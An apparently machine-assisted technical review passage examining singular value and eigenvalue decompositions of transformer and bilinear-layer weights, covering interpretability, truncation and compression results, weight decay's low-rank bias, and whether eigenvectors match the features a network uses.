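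The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, because the inputs had large components along those directions. Truncating a QK matrix by singular value could therefore delete the directions that determine where the head attends.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found a related problem when measuring which heads feed into which. The composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced for this gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Yamagiwa and colleagues ignored the singular values and measured only the overlap between the 64-dimensional spaces that two heads use. Their measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical spaces, and two random spaces in GPT-2 small score about 5.3 on average.

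Both measures were tested on a two-layer model with induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared. These heads depend on earlier heads that mark each position with the token before it. The overlap measure clearly picked out the connections from both main earlier heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score picked out only one.

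### Naming directions in CLIP without images

CLIP is a model trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space, so researchers can describe an output direction in its image network by comparing it with text. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 4,096 output directions in the last four layers of an open version of CLIP. Each layer has 16 heads, with 64 directions per head.

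They wrote each direction as a positively weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the concept that best matches the part of the direction not yet explained, with a bonus for concepts similar to those already chosen. The concepts for one direction were shades of red, for another winter scenes, and for a third things in pairs, such as "two girls" and "comedy duos".

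A language model rated these sets of concepts as coherent, but that is weak evidence because the algorithm includes a bonus for coherence. The editing experiments are more convincing. They used Waterbirds, a test that shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to select the directions whose concepts described backgrounds, then set those directions' singular values to zero.

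| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control removed the same number of singular values, so the gain can't come from removing part of the network alone. The labels must have identified directions that carry background information, even though the researchers derived them without any images. The advantage over TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on images, is fairly small.

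The same approach barely worked for unsafe content. The aim was for the model to retrieve safe images and captions even when the query was unsafe. Removing the directions labelled as nudity or violence raised the success rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The labelled directions may not include every direction that represents these concepts, and the edit left the text network, the MLP layers and most earlier layers unchanged.

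### MLP weights and the comparison with SAEs

Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply SVD to the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They treat each singular term as a unit in which one direction detects a pattern and the other determines the unit's output. They then measure each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions. They report finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

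SVD is fast because it needs no training, but its speed isn't evidence of whether singular vectors describe an MLP as well as SAE features do. The nonlinear function between the two MLP matrices also remains an obstacle.

The main experiments on attention heads also lack direct comparisons with SAE features. Franco and colleagues argue that SAEs are at a disadvantage because they learn from activations and ignore the weights, but their control is a random rotation. Gentile and colleagues note that SAEs require training and data, but they don't test SAE features on Waterbirds. Waterbirds would be a good place to start, because researchers could remove the same number of background directions with each method and compare the accuracy.

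## When can the small terms be dropped without harming performance?

For a bilinear layer, truncation comes with a guarantee. Order the eigenvalues of an interaction matrix Q by magnitude and keep the k strongest terms. The output along the chosen direction then changes by

|λₖ₊₁(vₖ₊₁·x)² + λₖ₊₂(vₖ₊₂·x)² + …| ≤ |λₖ₊₁| · ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. No deleted eigenvalue exceeds λₖ₊₁ in magnitude, and the squared projections of x onto perpendicular directions can't add up to more than ‖x‖². The bound holds for every input, and an input that lies exactly along vₖ₊₁ reaches it.

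For a particular input we can do better. The deleted terms depend only on the part of x that lies outside the kept eigenvectors, which has squared length

R = ‖x‖² − (v₁·x)² − … − (vₖ·x)².

The error is therefore at most |λₖ₊₁|·R. To check a classifier's choice between 5 and 6, we decompose the matrix for the difference between the two scores. If the difference computed from the kept terms is larger in magnitude than |λₖ₊₁|·R, the deleted terms can't reverse the choice.

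These bounds are usually far larger than the actual error. Language models typically rescale a layer's input so that its entries are about 1 in size, which makes ‖x‖² about 512 for a width of 512. Deleting eigenvalues of magnitude 0.01 could then cause an error of up to 5. But if the input's entries were independent Gaussian noise, each squared projection would average 1, and 500 deleted terms, half positive and half negative, would typically add up to only about 0.3.

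### Why a small eigenvalue can have a large effect

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. On average, an eigenvector contributes

λᵢ · vᵢᵀCvᵢ,

where C is the average of xxᵀ over the data, so vᵢᵀCvᵢ is the average squared projection onto the eigenvector. Suppose an eigenvalue is 0.1 and the inputs have a component of 10 along its eigenvector. The term contributes 0.1 · 10² = 10. A term with an eigenvalue of 1 and an input component of 1 contributes only 1, yet truncation by eigenvalue would delete the first term and keep the second.

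How much a term's contribution varies from one input to the next is a better measure of its importance than its average contribution. If a term adds 10 to the output for every input, we can replace it with the constant 10 without changing the output.

We can account for this by writing x = Sz, where SSᵀ = C. The entries of z are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Substituting gives xᵀQx = zᵀ(SᵀQS)z, so we can decompose SᵀQS instead of Q. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, truncating this matrix and adding a constant gives the smallest mean squared error that k terms can achieve. The disadvantage is that the decomposition now depends on data.

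### Digit classifiers

On MNIST, the plain eigenvalue ranking works well. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, counting positive and negative ones together, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. For their later models, they report a drop of about 0.01%, or one of MNIST's 10,000 test images, with only a handful of eigenvectors per digit.

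This truncation worked partly because the eigenvector with the highest average activation for a digit often also had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. The models were also trained with weight decay, which leaves fewer weak eigenvalues to truncate.

However, accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so truncation can change the scores without changing accuracy. The truncated model would probably misclassify the earlier 3 that looked like a 9, because the original result depended on many small terms. Such images are too rare to change the average accuracy much.

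### Arithmetic transformers

The main counterexample comes from *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained small transformers on three tasks at once: x + y, x·y and x² + y², all modulo 97. The tasks shared a stack of layers, but each had its own output matrix. Xu trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, and five strengths of weight decay. All of them learned the tasks, with average test accuracies above 97%.

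For each matrix in the shared layers, Xu subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights and truncated the difference. Keeping 50 terms per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared norm, but accuracy was at chance, about 1%. Xu writes that accuracy began to recover only at around 80 to 100 terms, but with 64 terms it already averaged 43% across the 15 models, ranging from 3% to 87%. Accuracy at 64 terms was lowest with the strongest weight decay.

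The weight changes weren't close to low rank. On average, it took about half of the terms to reach 90% of the squared norm, almost exactly as many as a random square matrix would need. Xu's result is therefore a good reason not to assume that keeping 88% of the norm preserves performance, but it doesn't show that the small terms matter when the spectrum is steep.

The flat spectrum may partly come from subtracting the starting weights. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. In Xu's smallest model, this alone would shrink the starting weights by a factor of several million, even at the weakest setting. The trained matrices therefore probably retain little of their random starting values, so the difference contains nearly all of those values with the sign reversed. Truncating the difference then leaves some of the original noise in the network.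 Truncating the trained matrices themselves would avoid this, but Xu doesn't report that test. This effect can't fully explain why such networks resist truncation, because Mehendale and Chopra's squaring network also needed about half of its directions.

Xu also saved copies of the weights throughout training and computed the directions along which they varied most. Projecting the total weight change onto five of these directions gave accuracies of 93–99%, and three were enough for many of the models. This shows that training followed a simple path, but it doesn't make the trained network smaller. Each direction contains one number for every weight in the model, so storing five of them takes five times as much space as storing the model. A single direction would be enough if we chose the total change from start to finish.

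We also can't apply Xu's result directly to bilinear layers, because it concerns weight changes rather than interaction matrices. Consider a bilinear layer with 512 inputs in which W and V are both the identity matrix. Both have full rank, so truncating either one deletes some inputs entirely. But if an output direction uses only five of the hidden neurons, its interaction matrix has rank five. We can therefore truncate interaction matrices in some layers whose weight matrices we can't truncate.

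### Small singular values in language models

Staats and colleagues tested truncation on a Pythia language model. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size, then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as all the query matrices. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity considerably for every type. For the query, key and value matrices, deleting groups of smaller singular values did less damage. In the MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

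Training produced some of these weak singular values. The MLP matrices aren't square, so their noise curve has a lower edge above zero, and a value well below that edge must have shrunk during training. The input directions of these terms also lined up with eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. If the activations are large along such a direction, the network may have learned to shrink the activations along it without removing them, and the remaining output could still matter, as in the example with an eigenvalue of 0.1. This is only a possible explanation, because the alignment measure doesn't include how much the activations vary along the matching direction.

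Small singular values seem to matter more after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They warn that truncating an aligned model could undo its alignment.

I don't think the experiment fully supports this conclusion. Only a model that loses terms before fine-tuning can repair the damage during fine-tuning. The Pythia results also show small singular values mattering without any fine-tuning. The warning about alignment is reasonable, but the researchers didn't test it.

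A smaller experiment with image classifiers showed that even untrained layers can be hard to truncate. The researchers froze a network's first two layers at their random starting weights and trained the rest. When they deleted singular values making up 80% of the sum in each of those two layers, accuracy fell from 46% to the level of random guessing. In a fully trained network, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. Later layers can apparently learn to depend on small details of a random matrix. Pythia's attention-output matrices, however, were among the least sensitive to deletion, even though they stay close to the noise curve.

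### When deletion improves the answers

Truncation can also make a language model more accurate. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which truncates a single weight matrix. They searched for the matrix and rank that gave the best accuracy on a fifth of a dataset, then measured accuracy on the rest.

Truncating one matrix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, from 13.3% to 24.1%. Averaged over eight tests, the gains were 8.2 percentage points for GPT-J, 6.2 for Llama 2 and 3.3 for RoBERTa. The improvements came mostly from truncating late MLP layers, while truncating early ones harmed performance. Truncation also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text in general, raising its perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 5.0.

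The corrected answers mostly concerned facts rare in the training data. To find out what the deleted terms did, Sharma and colleagues kept only those terms. The model then answered with either common words such as "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right type. They hypothesised that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word unless truncation removes the weaker ones.

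Later work suggests a more ordinary explanation. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". Truncation reduced the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. But the full model continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", which also names the right country. It also predicted "Spain" as the next word when the prompt ended with "in the country of". A test that checks only the next word can therefore wrongly indicate that a model lacks a fact when its answer starts with "the".

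Chen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer trained to recall a word from earlier in the text. In half of the training examples, a fixed generic word replaced the correct answer. The attention layers learned to find the right word, and the second MLP learned to predict the generic one. When the researchers deleted that MLP, the model gave the right word a probability of about 98%. In this account, truncating a late MLP weakens simple predictions, such as "the" after "in".

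This would also explain their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy with one or eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example, full / truncated | Eight examples, full / truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% / 66.1% | 82.7% / 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% / 46.1% | 56.0% / 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% / 73.6% | 79.7% / 77.0% |

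Truncation improved performance when the prompt gave little guidance but reduced it when the prompt gave more. Worked examples probably steer the model towards the right kind of answer as well as truncation does, without removing anything the model needs.

LASER's search is slow because it tests every candidate matrix separately. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, chose the candidates from the derivative of the loss with respect to each singular value, which is

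uᵢᵀGvᵢ,

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. A hundred examples were enough to calculate it. They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncated the blocks separately. On GPT-J, this made the search 52 times faster and raised the average gain from 8.2 to 9.2 points.

That improvement comes entirely from one test of logical reasoning, and I doubt it is real. The unmodified GPT-J scored 37.1% on it, and the best truncated version scored 62.9%. These scores add up to exactly 100% and the test has only two possible answers, so the model may have switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. RoBERTa, a very different model, also started at exactly 37.1%. Without this test, the faster method's average gain is 6.9 points, compared with 9.2 for LASER.

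The selection rule is also puzzling, because it favours matrices whose weak singular values have negative derivatives, and a negative derivative means that shrinking the value would increase the loss. Sreeram and colleagues tested only small, English-only models, so we can't tell from their results whether current large models would benefit.

### Weighting the SVD by activations

Researchers who compress language models usually want to preserve a matrix's outputs on real text, and plain SVD isn't designed for that. Let the columns of X be the inputs that a matrix W receives on some sample text. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) derives the squared output error of a replacement W′ as

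‖WX − W′X‖² = ‖(W − W′)S‖², where SSᵀ = XXᵀ.

The best rank-k replacement therefore comes from truncating WS instead of W, then multiplying by S⁻¹ to undo the weighting. This is the same change of variables used for interaction matrices above. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) credits its use here to a method called SVD-LLM, and notes that each singular value of WS equals the error from deleting its term.

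For example, suppose W multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the two inputs vary independently with typical sizes of 1 and 20. Their typical outputs are then 1 and 2, so the weighted version correctly keeps the second term, while plain SVD keeps the first. The weighting makes the directions harder to interpret, because they now depend on the sample text. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out that the input directions also stop being perpendicular.

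Shrinking a matrix by a given percentage requires deleting a larger percentage of its terms. A rank-r version of an n × n matrix needs 2nr numbers instead of n², so it saves space only if r is below n/2. Making the matrix 20% smaller therefore means deleting 60% of its terms.

Recent methods mostly address the effects of truncating many matrices at once. Compressing the early layers changes the inputs to later layers, so a weighting based on the original model's activations no longer matches those inputs. *AA-SVD* (2026) describes a formula that uses the changed inputs but is still designed to reproduce the original outputs. *LACE-SVD* (2026) describes a method that measures how much the loss rises when each layer is compressed, assigns ranks accordingly, then corrects the errors that build up in the residual stream.

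Some errors in a layer's outputs affect the final prediction much more than others, so matching the outputs can still preserve the wrong things. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, therefore weight both sides of the matrix. They first compress the model in the ordinary way and generate text with it. At each generated token, they compare the compressed model's predictions with the original's and calculate how sensitive the difference is to each layer's outputs. The truncation then minimises an error that combines this sensitivity with the size of the inputs. An evolutionary search chooses the rank of each matrix and can also swap terms near the cut-off, keeping a weaker one and deleting a stronger one.

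Tang and colleagues developed GA-SVD because they found that earlier compressed models were worse than the usual tests suggested. Models compressed with SVD-LLM lost much more accuracy on MBPP, which tests writing short programs, than on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer only requires ranking a few options correctly once, whereas an error in a program becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it. In experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, GA-SVD did better than the other SVD methods on both kinds of test, but the compressed models still lost some performance.

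### Where truncation has been safe

The clearest successes are classifiers where each output's spectrum falls off steeply and researchers truncate only one layer. The inputs to that layer stay the same, so errors don't build up. The test data also resembles the training data, and the right answer only has to score highest. MNIST meets all of these conditions. Truncating several layers can also work. An SVHN network kept its accuracy after ODT deleted about 70% of its dimensions, but ODT ranks directions by their effect on the whole network. Xu, by contrast, truncated 12 or 24 matrices independently at the same rank, and their spectra were nearly flat.

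Nobody has found a rule that makes it safe to delete most of the terms throughout a language model. Weighting by activations works better than ranking by singular value alone, but the truncated model still needs testing on the tasks that matter, including those that require long answers.

Average performance is a poor guide when the aim is to find rare behaviour, such as a response to a hidden trigger. A term that matters for one input in 10,000 barely affects accuracy, and weighting by typical activations makes it look even less important. In a bilinear layer, the quantity R from the start of this section is a partial check, because it is large when most of an input lies outside the kept eigenvectors. We should compute the deleted terms for such an input before trusting the truncated layer.

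## Why does training produce low-rank weights?

Truncation works best when the spectrum falls off steeply, and a network's random starting weights don't have such a spectrum. Weight decay, gradient descent and the task can all push a network towards low rank during training. In most experiments they act together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes.

### Weight decay on two factors

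In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For a single matrix, that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values. A singular value near zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, so weight decay does little to push it to exactly zero.

The situation is different when the network multiplies two matrices together, as an attention head does in its QK and OV matrices. Suppose the product W = ABᵀ contains the term σuvᵀ. The network can store this term as a·u in A and b·v in B, as long as ab = σ. The penalty a² + b² is smallest when a and b both equal √σ, which gives 2σ. Adding up all the terms gives

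smallest ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. No other way of splitting W costs less. Penalising the squared size of the factors therefore amounts to penalising the sum of the product's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Under this penalty, each unit of strength costs the same in a weak term as in a strong one, so a term that reduces the loss too little shrinks all the way to zero.

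Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work this out for a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the target has a singular value s, the trained product has s − λ in its place, or zero if s is smaller than the penalty strength λ. A single matrix with the same penalty has s/(1 + λ), so it never loses rank. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

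| Target | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single matrix | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

They also prove that the two penalties become equal exponentially fast during training, for any differentiable loss, provided that the weights stay bounded and the learning steps are very small. The loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only the penalty affects the difference between them:

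d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB).

Once this difference is close to zero, the penalty on the factors is the nuclear norm of the product. The pressure towards low rank therefore starts long before training converges. The factors also lose rank, because their singular values are then the square roots of the product's singular values.

### Three factors in a bilinear neuron

A bilinear neuron has three weight vectors: its rows w and v of the input matrices, and its column p of the output matrix. What it computes depends on their directions and on the product of their lengths, c = |w||v||p|. The average of three positive numbers is never less than the cube root of their product, so

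|w|² + |v|² + |p|² ≥ 3c^(2/3),

with equality when all three lengths are the same.

Because the exponent is less than 1, this penalty favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones. A single neuron with c = 1 has a penalty of 3. Eight neurons with the same directions, each with an eighth of the strength, together compute the same function, but their total penalty is 3 · 8 · (1/8)^(2/3) = 6. With only two factors, both versions would have the same penalty.

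Bazerque, Mateos and Giannakis (2013), in *Rank regularization and Bayesian inference for tensor completion and extrapolation*, proved the corresponding result for three-way arrays and used it to fill in missing entries in brain scans and gene data. (Their formula omits the factor of 3, which affects the strength of the penalty but not its preference for few terms.)

The penalty depends on the number of neurons, which can differ from the number of eigenvectors. One neuron can compute x₁x₂, which has eigenvalues +½ and −½, with a penalty of 3. The function ½x₁² + ½x₂² also has two eigenvalues of size ½, but they have the same sign, so it needs two neurons and has a penalty of about 3.8. Weight decay therefore penalizes a pair of eigenvalues less when their signs are opposite. It also doesn't guarantee a low-rank interaction matrix for every output, because the matrix for an output that uses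 several hundred of the remaining neurons can still have full rank.

*Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) shows that the smallest penalty for a product of L matrices is L times the sum of σ^(2/L), where σ is the strength of each term. Compared with a term of strength 1, a term of strength 0.01 adds 1% as much to the penalty with two factors, 5% with three and 40% with ten. In deep linear networks, the penalty is therefore nearly proportional to the number of terms. With more than two factors, the penalty is also nonconvex, so training can end in local minima with different ranks.

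In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi (2026) found a similar non-convex geometry in ReLU networks with more than two layers. Their result concerns the cost of whole functions, so it doesn't prove that the individual weight matrices become low-rank.

### Weight decay in practice

These results are exact for a squared penalty in the loss, but most language models are trained with AdamW. It rescales each weight's gradient individually and shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the two factors no longer change in the matching way that the proof requires. Kobayashi and colleagues show that AdamW has the same equilibrium points as a squared penalty of a different strength, but only under simplifying assumptions. The 3c^(2/3) formula is therefore only a rough guide for the bilinear models of Pearce and colleagues, which were also trained with AdamW.

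Experiments support the rough claim that weight decay lowers the rank of trained weights. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay only on the attention layers. More decay lowered the rank of both the QK and OV matrices, and the same happened in an image transformer.

The lower rank made little difference to the language models' predictions. With decay on the MLP layers fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with attention decay at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. MLP decay mattered more, since raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 when attention decay was 0.1.

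In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the paired attention factors had nearly equal sizes, and the squared penalty almost equalled the nuclear norm. Weight decay would produce this pattern, but we can't tell how much decay lowered the rank because we have no copy of LLaMA 2 trained without it.

### Strong directions are learned first

Gradient descent can produce low rank without any penalty. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, showed this for a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs. Under suitable starting conditions, the network learns each singular direction of the target independently. Let s be the direction's strength in the target, and a and b its strengths in the two layers. Then

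da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the other layer's strength, so if both start near zero, progress is slow at first. When a = b, the product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The learned value for a direction of strength s grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, then levels off at s. The time needed to learn the direction is inversely proportional to s, apart from a logarithmic factor.

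For example, the target matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. If both directions start at u = 0.001, then at time 2 the network has learned 98% of the strong direction and only 5% of the weak one. Stopping training then would leave a matrix close to rank one. A single-layer linear network would have learned 86% of each direction, because all its directions approach their targets at the same relative rate.

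By time 6, the two-layer network has learned both directions almost completely. The learning order therefore explains why a network has low rank partway through training, but not why the rank would stay low. The final rank is low only if training stops early, the hidden layer is narrow or the target has few directions. Weights along directions missing from the target stay near zero if they start there, but larger starting weights can leave unneeded terms, which fade slowly without weight decay.

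Training on random batches doesn't change this order. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting noise mainly slows learning. In a six-layer linear network, the rank still rose in steps as the network learned the target's five singular values from largest to smallest.

Nonlinear networks show a similar pattern, but the exact linear theory doesn't explain it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks singular values in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. The largest values grew fastest, as the theory predicts. But the theory also assumes that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers align, and in these networks they aligned only weakly.

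### What the task requires

A function that depends on few directions of the input needs few terms. The hidden-image classifier had one large eigenvalue because its rule depends on a single projection. But the exact table of scores for modular addition has full rank, and Xu's arithmetic transformers needed many terms.

The task and weight decay can also produce low-rank weights together. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) describes how adding linear layers to a ReLU network makes weight decay favour functions that depend on few input directions when several functions fit the training data.

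Yunis isolated the effect of the labels by training the same type of network on either true or random labels. An MLP fitted both perfectly, but its middle layers had much higher rank when it was trained on random labels. A convolutional network and a speech model gave similar results. Random labels have no shared pattern, so the network has to store more about individual examples.

In the digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, shifting the training images also raised the rank, because the network then needed several eigenvectors for the same stroke.

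### Does input noise lower or raise the rank?

Pearce and colleagues measured how weight decay and input noise affected the effective rank of their digit classifiers, using the formula given earlier. Weight decay lowered it.

Their paper contradicts itself about the effect of input noise. The main text says that more noise lowers the rank and cites an appendix as evidence, but the appendix says that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors. The labels on the appendix's graph don't resolve the contradiction, because the text and the caption disagree about which panel shows eigenvalues and which shows eigenvectors.

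The appendix's written account is more likely to be right. It agrees with another appendix, which says that noise mainly changes the eigenvectors and weight decay mainly changes the eigenvalues. There is also a mathematical reason to expect noise to raise the rank. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to every input of a bilinear layer, the variance of the output xᵀQx is

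4s²‖Qx‖² + 2s⁴(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The second part penalises squared eigenvalues, which favours spreading a computation over several eigenvectors. One eigenvalue of 1 contributes 2s⁴, while four eigenvalues of ¼ together contribute a quarter as much. Noise can also remove terms that fit a few unusual images, which would lower the rank, so we can't tell from the formula which effect is larger. Repeating the measurement would be easy and more convincing than either statement in the paper.

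### Grokking and larger networks

Yunis also measured rank during grokking, in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and a 12-layer MLP trained on MNIST. In both, the effective rank of the weight matrices fell at the same time as the validation loss. With limited training data and no weight decay, neither change happened.

However, when Yunis trained the transformer on 90% of the possible additions, it generalised and reached low rank without weight decay. This suggests that low rank can also come from the task and gradient descent. By contrast, Mehendale and Chopra's squaring network grokked without a fall in effective rank, perhaps because of its training objective.

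In the four larger types of network, effective rank fell in nearly all the weight matrices during training. Yunis then trained the image generator, speech model and language model with weight decay of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. More decay produced lower rank, and too much made the weights collapse. Moderate decay sometimes improved performance on new data, but weight decay also shrinks the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that lower rank caused the improvement.

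### Penalising singular values directly

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor at each step. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, October 2026) proposes subtracting the same amount from each singular value instead. If a matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, ordinary decay of 1% reduces them to 9.9 and 0.099. Subtracting 0.01 reduces them to 9.99 and 0.09, so the smaller value shrinks by 10% and the larger one by only 0.1%. The method approximates this step with a few matrix multiplications, which avoids computing an SVD.

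In a language model with 257 million parameters, spectral weight decay made the average effective rank 2.17 times lower than training without it, while validation loss rose by 1.10%. (Andriianov and colleagues use an entropy-based formula for effective rank.) They also compressed models with 500 million parameters, allowing the loss to rise by up to 4%:

| Training method | Compression | Speed-up on a GPU |
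|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay | 1.14× | 1.01× |
| Spectral weight decay | 1.89× | 1.18× |

The method also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. With 60% of the training labels randomised, it raised accuracy on correctly labelled MNIST test images by up to 17.8 percentage points over ordinary weight decay.

Spectral weight decay worked much less well when applied only in a short fine-tuning stage after pre-training, because reaching the same rank then raised the loss considerably more. With the same ordinary weight decay, the newer optimisers Muon and SOAP produced higher-rank weights than Adam. Adding spectral weight decay to Muon lowered the rank substantially only when it also raised the loss sharply.

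### Easier to interpret, or only smaller?

None of these experiments shows that lowering a model's rank makes it easier to interpret. Andriianov and colleagues tested compression, speed and resistance to wrong labels. Yunis suggests that low-rank models may be easier to interpret because there is less to study, but doesn't test this. Fewer terms would save work, but each could combine more unrelated patterns.

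In the digit classifiers, which are the closest thing to a test, lower rank didn't come with more readable eigenvectors. Weight decay lowered the rank without changing the leading eigenvectors much, while input noise made the images of those eigenvectors clearer and, if the appendix is right, raised the rank.

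## Are the eigenvectors the components the network uses?

The eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer is exact, but that doesn't imply that its terms are the components the network uses. The function 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² from an earlier section has two exact forms with different directions, so we can't determine from exactness alone which set of directions, if either, the network uses.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Eigendecomposition is behaviourally faithful along the chosen output direction. Taken literally, it is usually not explanatorily faithful, because each hidden neuron in a bilinear layer computes the product of two projections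 of the input, and generally no neuron computes the square of the input's projection onto an eigenvector.

### Two features 60 degrees apart

Suppose an output depends on two features with directions a and b, each of length 1, and the layer adds up their squared projections:

Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ.

Let the directions be 60 degrees apart, with a = (0.87, 0.5) and b = (0.87, −0.5). Then

```
Q = ( 1.5   0  )
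    (  0   0.5 )
```

The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The first points along a + b and the second along a − b, so neither is one of the features. The top eigenvector lies 30 degrees from both features, and an input containing only a activates it as much as an input containing only b.

No algorithm can recover a and b from Q alone, because for any angle θ, the vectors a·cos θ + b·sin θ and b·cos θ − a·sin θ give the same Q. Eigendecomposition selects the one pair of these vectors that is perpendicular.

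A second output can help identify the features. If another output has the matrix Q₂ = aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ, its top eigenvector is 15 degrees from b, so it still isn't a feature. But the eigenvectors of Q₂Q⁻¹ are exactly a and b, with eigenvalues 1 and 2. The layer's weights therefore determine the features, although no single interaction matrix does. This method fails when there are more features than dimensions, and researchers then need one that decomposes the whole bilinear tensor. Pearce and colleagues suggest learning a dictionary from the tensor, because its entries wouldn't have to be perpendicular.

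Repeating the training run wouldn't expose the problem, because every network that learned a and b with these strengths would have the same two eigenvectors. The high similarity between eigenvectors from different runs on MNIST is therefore no evidence that the eigenvectors are features.

### How much overlap does it take?

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. Many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If they do, the features cannot all be perpendicular. With 2,048 features in 512 dimensions, as in the SAE dictionary described at the start, the root-mean-square cosine between features is at least 0.038.

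Two features of equal strength produce eigenvectors along their sum and difference, however small their overlap is. When the features differ in strength, the top eigenvector lies closer to the stronger one. The table gives the angle between the top eigenvector and the stronger feature, a, when Q = aaᵀ + s·bbᵀ.

| Strength s of the weaker feature | Cosine 0.5 (60 degrees) | Cosine 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
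| 1 | 30° | 44° |
| 0.95 | 29° | 28° |
| 0.5 | 15° | 2° |
| 0.1 | 3° | 0.3° |

So the objection is strong when an output depends on many features of similar strength, and weak when one feature dominates, as in the hidden-image task. Pearce and colleagues roughly concede this, since they expect the perpendicular directions to limit interpretability mainly in high-rank spectra. In *Weight-based Decomposition* they add that a feature may be split among several eigenvectors, and that some eigenvectors may make sense only alongside others that tend to be active on the same inputs.

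### One eigenvector with several meanings

An eigenvector can also combine unrelated features that are perpendicular. Squaring the projection makes this easy, because positive and negative projections then have the same effect. The eigenvector for the digit 1 that responds to two slants is a mild case, and the one for "swim" that also responds to getting dressed is a more serious one.

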